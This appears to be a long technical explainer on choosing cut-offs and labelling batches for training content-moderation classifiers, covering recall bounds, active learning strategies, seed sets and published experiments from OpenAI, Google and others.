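Lin and colleagues evaluated models only on the prompts that people had labelled, arguing that the rest would have little or no effect on the results. They were right not to treat the discarded prompts as known negatives, because those labels came from Perspective and a model that correctly flagged a toxic prompt among them would be marked wrong. The effect on recall is probably small. If the filter missed 2% of the toxic prompts, it lost about 11, and at the 11% limit about 60, compared with roughly 720 in the dataset. However, the missing prompts are likely to be the ones with no openly toxic words, which matter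 most for improving a model. Excluding the discarded prompts also leaves out any false positives a model would produce on them, so its precision looks better than it would on real traffic. Labelling a few hundred of them at random, and weighting the results, would have addressed both problems.

HateBERT's reported precision of 6.3% is too low to fit this description of the evaluation. About 13% of the human-labelled prompts are toxic and HateBERT finds 77.3% of them, so its precision on the human-labelled prompts would be about 10% even if it also flagged every harmless one. At least this figure, then, seems to have been calculated with the discarded prompts included. The recall figures would be the same either way, because every prompt recorded as toxic is in the human-labelled part.

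Newer models do better on ToxicChat. *Omni-UBench* (2026) reports F1 scores from 0.36 to 0.84 for recent models, compared with 0.21 for OpenAI's model and 0.05 for Perspective in the original study. A team repeating the exercise with a newer model could probably discard as many prompts and miss fewer toxic ones, but it would still have to check that.

### Checking what the filter discarded

Teams sometimes skip the check. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comment threads, the researchers used GPT-4o to select about 10% of the threads. They assumed this would keep most of the toxicity, because language models tend to label too much text as toxic. But language models don't always err in that direction. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), two researchers reviewed 1,874 conversations where a second model had flagged a language model's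 label as doubtful. They changed 155 labels from non-toxic to toxic and only 14 the other way.

As in the invented log, labelling more of the messages above the cut-off would not reveal the positives below it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by imagining two logs that are identical above the cut-off. Every message below it is negative in one log and positive in the other. The messages above the cut-off would get the same labels in both, so someone has to read a sample of those below it to tell the logs apart.

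Often the sample contains no positives at all. Suppose a share $p$ of the discarded messages are positives. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen ones are all negatives is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 labels with no positives, the true rate could still be about 1%, and after 600, about 0.5%.

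Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, made a check of this kind. They collected 277,902 German comments from political parties' TikTok accounts to study hostility towards immigrants. They first used the language model Llama 3.3 to filter out comments that did not discuss immigration. Whether a comment discusses immigration is easier to judge than whether it is hostile, and is a sensible criterion for a filter that should miss little. The filter discarded 251,928 comments and kept 25,974. The researchers then had another model, GPT-5.2, check 500 of the discarded comments, and it found no reference to immigration in any.

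By the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the discarded comments could still be hostile to immigrants, which is about 1,500. GPT-5.2 labelled 5,651 of the kept comments as hostile. If both numbers were right, the filter's recall could be as low as 79%. It may well be much higher, but 500 comments are too few to show that. (The researchers also balanced the sample by party, so the bound is only approximate unless each party's share of the sample matched its share of the discarded comments.)

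The bound also assumes that the checker makes no mistakes, and the checker here was a language model. Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people check a sample too. If a checker is known to catch at least a certain share of positives, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the bound by that share. At 80%, the bound would rise from about 1,500 missed comments to about 1,900. But GPT-5.2 might catch a much smaller share of the comments that Llama missed, since both models could miss the same coded phrases.

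Tighter bounds require many more labels. To show that the filter had lost no more than about 100 comments, the researchers would have needed roughly 7,500 labels, all negative. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method can do much better without assumptions about the discarded items. The number of labels must grow in proportion to the size of the discarded pile divided by the number of misses to be ruled out.

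This kind of check is too weak for very rare content. Lawyers who use software to search documents for a court case have long sampled the unread pile to estimate "elusion", the share of it that is relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in that field on samples of 2,399 documents, enough for a margin of error of two percentage points. The low cut-off in the invented log discards 599,420 messages, and two percent of those is about 12,000, twelve times the number of positives in the entire log. If the team labelled 2,399 of the discarded messages and found no positives, then by the rule of three, there could still be about 750 misses. The cut-off actually misses 20 positives, so recall is 98%. But even if the team knew about all 980 positives above the cut-off, the check could only show that recall is at least 57%.

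### Choosing a cut-off in practice

The team should start by labelling a random trial sample from the whole log, as Lin and colleagues did. The sample needs enough positives to estimate recall. If a cut-off keeps all of 59 positives, the rule of three gives a lower bound of about 95% on recall. Finding 59 positives takes about 820 labels at ToxicChat's toxicity rate, but about 59,000 at a prevalence of 0.1%. For rare categories, the team will have to add positives from user reports, keyword searches or a different model, and treat the resulting estimate of recall as rough. Positives that people found only by reading messages above an old cut-off don't help, because they all scored above it.

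Next, the team plots recall against workload. For each possible cut-off, it uses the trial labels to calculate the share of positives kept, and the scores alone to count the messages kept in the full log. The curve usually rises steeply and then flattens. The team can lower the cut-off until the next few positives would require more labelling than they are worth, or until the pool is as large as the team can handle.

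Each category needs its own curve. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the moderation model's average precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. The scores are 0.950 for sexual content, 0.673 for instructions for self-harm and 0.637 for threatening harassment. When a model separates positives from negatives less well, the team has to keep more messages to reach the same recall. The team should keep a message that passes the cut-off in any category, so each category can add to the workload. If eight categories each keep a different 5% of the log, the pool is 40% of the log. A team that cannot handle a pool that large can raise the cut-offs for milder categories and leave those for threats and self-harm low.

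The team then checks the chosen cut-offs by labelling new samples of what they keep and what they discard. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example with 100,000 sentences, of which a filter keeps 30,000. Annotators label 500 of the kept sentences and find 100 relevant ones, then label 300 of the discarded sentences and find none. With 95% confidence overall, there are at least 4,983 relevant sentences among those kept and at most 853 among those discarded. Recall is therefore at least 4,983 / (4,983 + 853), or 85%. One relevant sentence among the 300 would lower this bound to 79%, and two would lower it to 75%. If the bound is too low, the team can use these labels to choose a better cut-off, but it needs new labels to test that cut-off.

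The cut-off needs to be checked again when the moderation model changes version. OpenAI tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and that rules based on its scores may need recalibration. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a later version of Perspective moved about 10,000 prompts in one dataset from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number classified as toxic. The paper also reports that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. A long jailbreaking prompt with its harmful request at the end could therefore have scored below ToxicChat's cut-off, however harmful the request was.

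Changes in traffic can also make a cut-off obsolete, for example when a chatbot opens to younger users or a new slang term spreads. The team can track the share of messages above the cut-off without any labels, and a jump or drop in that share is an early sign of a problem. Harmful messages that use new slang may score below the cut-off while the share stays almost unchanged, so annotators should also read a fresh sample of discarded messages every few months.

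## Filling a labelling batch

A cut-off usually leaves far more messages than annotators can read. In the invented log, the middle cut-off keeps 20,780 messages and the low one keeps 400,580, while a team may only have time to label 2,000 in a round. Labelling the 2,000 highest-scoring messages would find the most positives in that round. But many of them would resemble examples the model already detects, so training on them would do little to improve the next model on borderline messages or low-scoring positives. Teams therefore usually fill a batch from several sources.

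### What each part is for

Likely positives are items with high scores, and they supply examples that random labelling rarely finds. Drawing them at random from everything above a cut-off is better than working down from the top, because the highest scores tend to go to the most blatant messages. The ones that turn out to be harmless are useful too, because they are examples of what the model mistakes for harmful messages.

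Labelling items the model is uncertain about refines the boundary between positives and negatives. If a model scores an explicit death threat at 0.98 and an annotator confirms it, retraining on that label changes the model very little. A label for "You'll regret this", scored at 0.5, shifts the model noticeably whichever way the annotator decides.

The team draws the random share of a batch from all traffic, regardless of score. This adds examples of what users actually write to the training data, including ordinary topics that the model never flags. It can also find any kind of positive the model misses, but only slowly. In the invented log, 400 random messages have only about an 8% chance of including any of the 200 positives below the middle cut-off. Choosing uncertain items may be even less effective at finding the kinds of positive the model misses. In *Active Learning for Finding a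 Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) found that, on a hate speech dataset, uncertainty-based strategies recovered less of the subgroups missing from the first labels than random sampling did.

### Measuring how unsure a model is

The simplest measure, least confidence, is one minus the probability of the most likely class. Here $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$:

$$u_{\text{LC}} = 1 - \max_c p_c$$

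Andersen and Maalej (2022), in *Efficient, Uncertainty-based Moderation of Neural Networks Text Classifiers*, used it to decide which of a classifier's verdicts people should check. Entropy takes the probabilities of all the classes into account:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

With two classes, the probabilities are $p$ and $1-p$, and least confidence becomes

$$u_{\text{LC}} = \tfrac{1}{2} - \left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

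Least confidence is highest at $p = 0.5$ and falls steadily on both sides. Entropy does the same, because it has equal values at $p$ and $1-p$ and its slope, $\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}$, is positive below 0.5 and negative above it. Both measures therefore rank items identically, by their distance from 0.5. For example, a message with a score of 0.3 has a least confidence of 0.3 and an entropy of 0.88, while one with a score of 0.9 has a least confidence of 0.1 and an entropy of 0.47.

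Least confidence and entropy can rank messages differently when there are three or more classes. Suppose a guard model that labels messages "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe" gives one message probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225. Least confidence ranks the first message as more uncertain, at 0.50 against 0.45. Entropy ranks the second higher, at 1.44 bits against 1.07, because its probability is spread across all three classes.

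Most moderation models make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each category, so a team can use either measure after correcting the scores for its own traffic.

Disagreement between models is another sign of uncertainty. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, which is about marking noun phrases in sentences, describes one way to get several models from one set of labels. It splits the labelled data into three parts, trains each of three models on a different pair of parts, and sends annotators the sentences on which the models disagree most. When $M$ models each give a score $p_m$, with an average of $\bar{p}$, one measure of disagreement is mutual information:

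$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

If two models both give a message 0.5, the average is 0.5 and $I$ is 0. If one gives 0.05 and the other 0.95, the average is still 0.5, but $I$ is 0.71. The first message may be ambiguous under the written policy, in which case labelling more messages like it would not help much. At least one model is confidently wrong about the second message, and a label would show which one.

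Running several models over a whole log takes a lot of compute, and the benefit may be small. Andersen and Maalej averaged the scores of five separately trained networks on toxic Wikipedia comments. For DistilBERT, a small language model, the chance that a wrong verdict looked more uncertain than a right one rose only from 89.5% to 91.4%. However, they were looking for errors to correct and did not test whether averaging helps choose better training data. A team that already runs both a low-compute model and a better one can compare their scores without any extra model runs.

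### OpenAI's selection procedure

Markov and colleagues at OpenAI describe a procedure that combines all three parts. They draw a large random sample of production text, mask personal data, and score every text with the latest model. They then make three selections in parallel. The first is a random selection from the whole sample, the second is a random selection from the texts that score above a cut-off in a given category, and the third takes the texts whose score in a category is closest to 0.5.

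The team then merges the selections and adjusts how much of the batch comes from each group of texts, where a group shares some piece of metadata. The paper does not name the metadata, but the customer or application that sent a prompt would be an obvious choice. Each group's share is proportional to the square root of its size $n_g$:

$$\text{share}_g = \frac{\sqrt{n_g}}{\sum_h \sqrt{n_h}}$$

Suppose the selections contain 9,000 texts from one application and 100 from another. Sampling in proportion to size would give the first 98.9% of the batch and the second 1.1%. Sampling in proportion to the square root of size (94.9 and 10) would change the shares to 90.5% and 9.5%. In a batch of 100, the small application would get about 10 places instead of 1, and each of its texts would be about 9.5 times as likely to be included as a text from the large application. Equal shares would give the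 small application 50 places, which is a lot for what may be one developer's unusual prompts.

A small application can run out of texts before it fills its share of the batch. In a batch of 2,000, a share of about 9.5% would be 191 texts, but the small application has only 100, so the team would have to give the remaining 91 places to the other application.

OpenAI adjusted the mix of strategies as traffic changed and according to which categories it most wanted to improve.

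### What the experiment found

Markov and colleagues compared this procedure with random selection. Both runs started from the same 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the team trained a model, tested it on about 5,500 production texts, used it to score 500,000 more, and chose about 2,000 of those for labelling. They then added the newly labelled texts to the training set.

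| Category | Random selection | OpenAI's procedure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 times |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 times |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 times |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 times |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 times |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 times |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 times |
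| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 times |
| Any of these | 3.4% | about 40% | 12 times |

If the percentages cover all three rounds, annotators found about 111 examples of self-harm and 40 hateful threats with the procedure, compared with about five and two in the random run. The procedure clearly found more, but the size of the gain in each category is uncertain because the random counts are so small.

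OpenAI's procedure increased the rare categories and the common ones by similar factors, so it barely changed the balance between them. Random selection found about 17 sexual texts for every one about self-harm, and the procedure found about 14. The pools contained enough self-harm texts for it to pick more. If they were as common as in the random selection, each pool of 500,000 texts contained around 450 of them, and the procedure picked about 37. A team that mainly needs self-harm examples should reserve part of the batch for them.

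The models trained on the selected texts also improved more in every category than those trained on randomly chosen texts. The paper reports an improvement of up to tenfold from active learning in rare categories. However, it does not explain how the team chose the 5,500 test texts. If they were chosen at random, only about five would involve self-harm and about two would contain hateful threats, too few to compare the models reliably in those categories.

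Markov and colleagues also did not test the three selections separately or publish how much of the batch each one filled. Likely positives alone might have worked just as well, or the uncertain items might have mattered most. Outsiders can't rerun the experiment because the production data are private. The team lists more rigorous experiments, including ones that combine uncertainty with variety, as future work. Some subcategories still had very few positives after several rounds, so the team had a language model write new examples for them, which annotators then labelled.

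### Duplicates, templates and prolific users

If 300 people paste the same jailbreaking prompt into a chatbot, each with a different request at the end, all 300 messages could get similar scores and enter the batch together. Labelling the last 290 would add little. Repetition can also lead a model to associate a label with an irrelevant feature. OpenAI's team found that its model gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets.

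Removing exact duplicates is easy. To find near-duplicates, a team can use a language model to compute an embedding for each text, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Software then groups texts with similar embeddings into clusters, and the team adds only a few from each cluster to the batch.

To fill its labelling batch for *ShieldGemma*, Google's team started with about 134,000 texts, mostly synthetic, and clustered their embeddings. An earlier Google model scored each text. The team kept the texts with scores closest to 0.5, plus 10% of those the model scored confidently, in case some of those scores were wrong. It then took texts from each cluster in turn until it had 15,000 to label. This gives a cluster of 20 texts as many places as a cluster of 2,000, until the smaller one runs out. The team did not compare the result with a random selection.

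*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem with image advertisements. The system it describes first picks out suspicious images. It then removes those it reviewed on earlier days, removes duplicates within the batch, and picks a varied sample of the rest. These steps cut 400 million images to about 400,000. A language model reviewed those, and copying its labels to near-duplicates doubled the number of ads labelled as violations.

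Copying labels between similar messages is riskier with chat, because "I want to die" and "I don't want to die" may have very similar embeddings, and a single word can turn a threat into a joke. A near-duplicate filter that is too aggressive may also discard the misspelled and disguised versions of a message that are most useful for training. The team should read a sample of the pairs the filter marks as duplicates before relying on it.

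A team can select for variety before it has a model. For *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) collected online abuse against women and gender minorities in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. They chose the first batch in each language, 50 or 100 items, by clustering alone. Once they had enough labels to train a model, they selected items by combining the model's entropy with a measure of variety.

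A per-user quota can stop one person from filling the batch. Clustering by meaning won't, since a single user can write about many things. The team might allow at most five messages per user and ten per template, and reserve a minimum number of places for each rare category. The limits should apply only to the parts of the batch chosen by score, because the random share has to reflect real traffic.

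### What Google's advertising experiment shows

Google has reported a much larger saving in labels. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a method for enforcing advertising policies, such as a ban on clickbait. A language model first labels a large set of ads as clickbait or benign, using only a description in its prompt. Software then clusters the two sets separately. Where the clusters overlap, it finds pairs of very similar ads that the model labelled differently and sends them to experts. If there are too many pairs, it favours those that cover more of the range of ads.

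The team uses the expert labels both to train the model and to measure its progress, so it splits them at random between training and evaluation. The team repeats the process until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or until the model stops improving.

Krause and Chang tested the method on an easier and a harder task, with two sizes of model. They measured agreement with experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one.

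| Model size and task | About 100,000 crowdsourced labels | 250 to 450 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

With a few hundred labels instead of 100,000, roughly 220 to 400 times fewer, the smaller model did about as well and the larger one did much better. The 10,000 in the title refers to larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results.

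The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the selection contributed. Experts replaced crowdworkers, whose labels had agreed with the experts' at only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. The share of positives also rose from about 5% to about 40%. In a fairer test of the selection, experts would have labelled the same number of ads chosen more simply, such as at random from those the model flagged. Krause and Chang say that the method reliably beats crowdsourced data only when the experts' agreement is above 0.8, which is hard to achieve for something like harassment.

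The method looks for similar ads with opposite labels, so it misses a violating ad if the model labels that ad and all similar ads as benign.

### Finding candidates without the score

Other signals can help a team find positives with low scores. *Open Sourcing Roblox PII Classifier* (Roblox, 2025) describes how the company chose chat for training a model that detects attempts to share or request personal information. Its two most effective methods were uncertainty sampling and looking for users whom the existing filter had flagged in some conversations but not in the ones that followed. A user who has just been blocked may rephrase the request until it gets through, so the unflagged conversations are a good place to find new wordings that evade the filter. Roblox gives no figures for either method on its own.

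Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, relies on its users' reactions. In *VLM as Policy*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew 50,000 training videos from four queues: highly rated videos, videos with more than 30 reports, videos that over half of users disliked, and widely viewed videos with over 80% negative comments. A chatbot developer could similarly use reports and thumbs-down ratings, but these signals miss some harms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) notes that some users don't report content they were looking for. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for self-harm instructions and gets them is unlikely to report the response or rate it down.

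A team can also find new positives through their similarity to ones it already has. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a network of Google ads that links those with similar images or landing pages. The software starts from ads that people had labelled offensive, passes the label along the links, and then samples borderline cases among the ads it reaches. This can find an offensive ad that combines new wording with a familiar image.

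Kumar and colleagues also sampled both ads that Google showed and ads that its filters had rejected. Training only on the ads shown would have left out the offensive ones that the filters were catching. Similarly, if a chat platform blocks some messages and the pool contains only delivered ones, the new model may never learn to recognise what the old filter already stops.

### A batch of 2,000 for the invented log

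The invented log has 1,299 messages above the high cut-off, of which 300 are positives. Suppose that after correcting the scores, the team finds that 400 of these messages score between 0.3 and 0.7, and that half of the 400 are positives. Suppose also that it has a list of 4,000 messages that scored below the middle cut-off but that a user reported, or that came soon after a flagged message from the same user. The list contains 40 positives. The team could then fill its batch like this:

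| Part | Messages available | Positives among them | Labels | Chance of selection | Positives expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain: corrected score from 0.3 to 0.7 | 400 | 200 | 400 | 100% | 200 |
| Likely positives: the rest above the high cut-off | 899 | 100 | 400 | 44.5% | 44 |
| Weaker flags: between the middle and high cut-offs | 19,481 | 500 | 600 | 3.08% | 15 |
| Other signals: unflagged messages on the list | 4,000 | 40 | 200 | 5% | 2 |
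| Random share: the whole log | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 0.04% | 0.4 |

The team labels every uncertain message because these refine the boundary and, since half of them are positives, also supply the most positive examples. Only 11% of the likely positives are actually positive, but that is over 100 times the rate in the log. The weaker flags get 600 places because they include 95% of the model's false positives, and labelling them should help the next model flag fewer harmless messages.

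The other signals get 200 places even though they should yield only about two positives, because those are positives the model missed. Finding two missed positives by random sampling would take about 10,000 labels. A fifth of the batch is random, which is enough to keep ordinary conversation in the training data and to build up a sample of real traffic over many rounds.

This batch should contain about 262 positives, compared with about two in a random batch. The 2,000 highest-scoring messages would contain at least 318 positives, but none of those the model missed. For a more common category, or with a better model, the team could give more of the batch to the random share and the other signals.

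The team should record each message's inclusion probability, the chance it had of being chosen for labelling, because it will need these figures to estimate rates for the whole log. A message may have two ways into the batch. If its chance is $q$ in one of the first four parts and $r$ in the random share, and the draws are independent, its inclusion probability is

$$\pi = 1 - (1-q)(1-r)$$

A message with a weaker flag has a $1 - 0.9692 \times 0.9996$, or 3.12%, chance of being picked by at least one of the two draws. For an unflagged message that is not on the list, the chance is 0.04%. If both draws pick the same message, the team labels it only once. This should happen to less than one message per batch on average.

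Quotas change these probabilities, so the team should apply them before the draw. Suppose one user wrote 50 of the 400 uncertain messages and the limit is five. The team labels five of the 50 at random, so each has a 10% chance of being labelled instead of 100%, ignoring the random share. The 45 freed places can go to the likely positives, which raises their chance to 445 in 899, or 49.5%. If the team drew the batch first and then deleted messages to meet the quota, each message's chance would depend on which other messages it drew, and would be much harder to calculate.

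A team that prefers not to divide the log into bands can let the chance of selection rise smoothly with the score. Dobi and colleagues describe such a system at Pinterest. Without its adjustment for how many people saw each item, which a team choosing chat messages can leave out, the usual setting gives message $j$ with score $s_j$ the following chance of being picked in each draw:

$$p_j = \frac{s_j + \varepsilon}{\sum_k (s_k + \varepsilon)}$$

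The small constant $\varepsilon$ gives every message some chance of being picked. If it is 0.01, a message with a score of 0.9 is 91 times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0. Taking only the highest scores, or the scores nearest 0.5, gives every other message no chance, and no later weighting can correct for that.

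## Starting the loop and testing whether active learning beats random sampling

A team starting on a new category or a new written policy has no model of its own to choose the first batch. To train one, it needs some labelled examples, called the seed set. For rare content, the seed set has to include positives that random labelling would hardly ever find. How the team finds these positives affects what the loop finds later.

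### The loop as an algorithm

Silcock and Löwe write the loop with $D$ for the whole log, $L_t$ for the items labelled after $t$ rounds, and $f_t$ for the model trained on $L_t$.

1. Label a seed set $L_0$ with both positives and negatives, and set $t = 0$.
2. Train $f_t$ on $L_t$.
3. Use $f_t$ to score the pool, which is everything in $D$ that nobody has labelled yet.
4. Choose a batch $Q_{t+1}$ of $b$ items from the pool.
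5. Have annotators label the batch, and add it to the rest: $L_{t+1} = L_t \cup Q_{t+1}$.
6. Add one to $t$ and return to step 2. When the budget runs out or a stopping rule applies, train a final model on all the labels and stop.

To test whether active learning helps, researchers run this loop with a selection strategy in step 4, run it again with random selection, and compare the final models. They usually simulate the annotators by taking a dataset that people have already labelled, hiding the labels, and revealing each one only when the loop selects that example.

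In step 2, researchers often retrain from the original pretrained model, because continuing from the last round's model can overfit it to the earliest labels. Small batches use labels more efficiently because the model improves between selections. In *Is More Data Better?*, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) simulated the loop on abusive Wikipedia comments and tweets, and found that batches of 50 needed fewer labels than batches of 100 or 500. However, a team may have to pay its annotators while the model retrains, which favours larger batches.

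### Getting the first labels

A random seed set often fails when positives are rare. Kirk and colleagues tried seed sets of 20 random Wikipedia comments. A third of the runs failed when 10% of the comments were abusive, and all of them failed at 5%. At 5%, a set of 20 random comments has a 64% chance of including at least one abusive comment, so either the runs were unlucky or one or two abusive examples were too few. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 98% of such seed sets would contain no positives, and a team would need about 3,000 random labels for a 95% chance of finding one.

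Keywords are the usual alternative. Kirk and colleagues took 652 terms from earlier research on abuse and treated a text as probably abusive if these terms made up more than 5% of its words. On Wikipedia, this rule wrongly flagged only 0.5% of harmless comments, but it missed 72% of the abusive ones. If it did equally well on the invented log, it would flag 5,277 messages, including 282 positives. The team could then collect 50 positives with about 940 labels, but all 50 would contain well-known abusive words, so none would be threats made in ordinary words.

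The bias of a keyword is hard to predict. Silcock and Löwe give the example of searching for news about contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to be useful, and "birth control" seems precise, but articles that use it lean heavily towards Catholic views.

An existing moderation model can also supply the seed set. In *LAUD* (Chou and Chou, 2025), a language model guessed from product names which of 100,000 products were coffee, and a person labelled 16 of its most confident guesses, half from each class, as the seed set. After nine rounds of uncertainty sampling, with 160 labels in total, an estimated 98% of the products that the new model classed as coffee were coffee. A model trained only on examples picked from the confident guesses reached 96.5%, but it classed 1,102 products as coffee instead of 4,249. At those precisions, the loop found about four times as many coffee products. High-confidence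 examples therefore cover a narrow range of cases, and for abuse they would mostly be blatant ones.

Some teams write labelling rules, such as "an insult within five words of a group's name". *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets users define such rules without programming. The rules roughly label the whole dataset, and people then review the items where the model is least confident and the rules disagree most. Rules have the same gaps as keywords, but this review can at least catch their false positives.

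Public datasets provide many labels for free, but their text often looks nothing like chat. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI found that public examples were mostly short and came from sites such as Wikipedia and Twitter, while the prompts in their own traffic were much longer. They trained models on three sets of data and tested them on that traffic. The figures are average precision, where 1 is perfect.

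| Training data | Self-harm | Hate | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.063 | 0.417 | 0.165 |
| The same, plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples | 0.086 | 0.551 | 0.093 |
| The same, plus 60,000 labelled production texts | 0.621 | 0.843 | 0.443 |

Labels from the team's own traffic made by far the biggest difference for self-harm. Before the team had any, it could partly make up for the lack with a training method that discourages the model from representing public and production texts differently. The method needs only unlabelled production text. It raised the self-harm figure from 0.063 to 0.281 when all the labels came from public data, but only from 0.621 to 0.632 once the model had production labels.

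### Synthetic examples

When public data had too few examples of self-harm or graphic violence, OpenAI's team had GPT-3 write some. Templates specified the narrator, the narrator's age, when the event happened, the type of text, and a word to include. For self-harm, they also banned the phrase "self-harm" so that a model could not learn to look for it. The team used these texts to train both a first model and the annotators, but the texts cover only the situations that the template's author thought of.

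The 69,000 curated examples in the table were meant instead to correct an early model that gave "black women" a high hate score. The team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled them with either a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless. From these pairs, the model could learn that neither an insult nor the mention of a group is enough to make a sentence hateful. Hate detection improved, but the detection score for graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093, so a team should check every category after adding synthetic data for one.

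Later, when the team had a large set of good labels, it generated about twice as many synthetic examples and labelled them automatically, counting every answer to a prompt for undesired text as undesired. Adding this data made the model worse. Markov and colleagues do not say how much worse, but they suspect that wrong labels were the cause. They point out that the earlier studies in which synthetic data helped had only a handful of real labels to begin with. They also warn that public data can help at the start and hurt later. A team should therefore record where each example came from, so that it can retrain without the seed set once it has enough labels from its own log.

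### Strategies that look beyond the model's predictions

Uncertainty sampling depends on the model's scores, which are biased if the seed set has trained the model to recognize only a narrow range of abuse. BALD has the same problem. It runs one network several times with random parts switched off and selects the items on which the predictions disagree most. Other strategies use the model's embeddings of the texts.

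Core-Set selects the item that is farthest from everything already covered. Where $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of item $x$, $L$ the labelled items and $S$ the items chosen so far for this batch, the score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \min_{x' \in L \cup S} \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert$$

The team adds the item with the highest score to $S$, recalculates, and continues until the batch is full.

BADGE combines variety with uncertainty. For each item, it assumes that the model's most likely class is correct and calculates the gradient, which is the change that training on this label would make to the model's last layer. It then picks items one by one, favouring those whose gradients are far from the ones already picked. With two classes, the length of the gradient is proportional to

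$$(1 - p_{\max})\,\lVert h(x) \rVert$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely class and $h(x)$ is the input to the last layer. If the inputs are equally long, an item scored at 0.5 has a gradient 25 times as long as one scored at 0.02. Items that the model confidently dismisses all have gradients close to zero. BADGE therefore treats them as nearly identical, however much the texts differ, and rarely picks them.

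Discriminative active learning ignores the scores entirely and looks for items unlike those people have already labelled. Silcock and Löwe implemented it for batches of 100 as follows:

1. Train the classifier on the labelled items, and record how it represents every item just before its last layer.
2. Train a second, smaller network, the discriminator, to tell labelled items from unlabelled ones using these representations. Its unlabelled examples are a random sample at most ten times the size of the labelled set.
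3. Stop training once the discriminator is right about more than 98% of its examples.
4. Select the five unlabelled items that the discriminator is most certain are unlabelled.
5. Count those five as labelled, train a new discriminator, and select five more. Repeat until the batch has 100 items.

If every hateful comment in the seed set attacks Muslims, a comment attacking Jews may score 0.01, too low for uncertainty sampling to select it. The discriminator can still pick it because nothing similar is in the labelled set. Step 5 keeps the batch from filling up with near-copies of that comment.

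### A seed set that covers only one religion

Silcock and Löwe tested this situation on a dataset of 39,565 social media comments. They looked for hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of the training data. Each run started with 100 labelled comments, including 50 hateful ones that were all directed at Muslims, and added 100 more labels in each of ten rounds. The researchers then measured how much of the hate speech against the other groups the final model found in a test set. The test set contained 63 hateful comments directed at those groups and 47 directed at Muslims.

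In a parallel test on news articles, the positives were world news and sport, which together made up 1% of the articles, but the positives in the seed set were all world news. The table shows averages over 25 runs. Contrastive active learning picks items that resemble labelled ones but get different predictions. The two class-balanced variants apply discriminative active learning to a pool with more predicted positives.

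| Strategy | Recall, other religions | Recall, Muslims | F1, hate speech | Recall, sport | F1, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 17% | 49% | 0.13 | 56% | 0.41 |
| Least confidence | 2% | 10% | 0.06 | 90% | 0.73 |
| BALD | 9% | 23% | 0.10 | 87% | 0.68 |
| Core-Set | 16% | 30% | 0.10 | 90% | 0.69 |
| BADGE | 10% | 22% | 0.12 | 91% | 0.71 |
| Contrastive | 14% | 20% | 0.12 | 86% | 0.70 |
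| Discriminative | 55% | 53% | 0.16 | 91% | 0.63 |
| Class-balanced, version 1 | 37% | 34% | 0.18 | 91% | 0.67 |
| Class-balanced, version 2 | 12% | 29% | 0.14 | 90% | 0.72 |

On average, the model trained with least-confidence sampling found about one of the 63 comments, the one trained with random sampling about 11, and the one trained with discriminative active learning about 35. The F1 score of discriminative active learning was not significantly below the best in the column, so its higher recall did not come with a clearly worse model overall.

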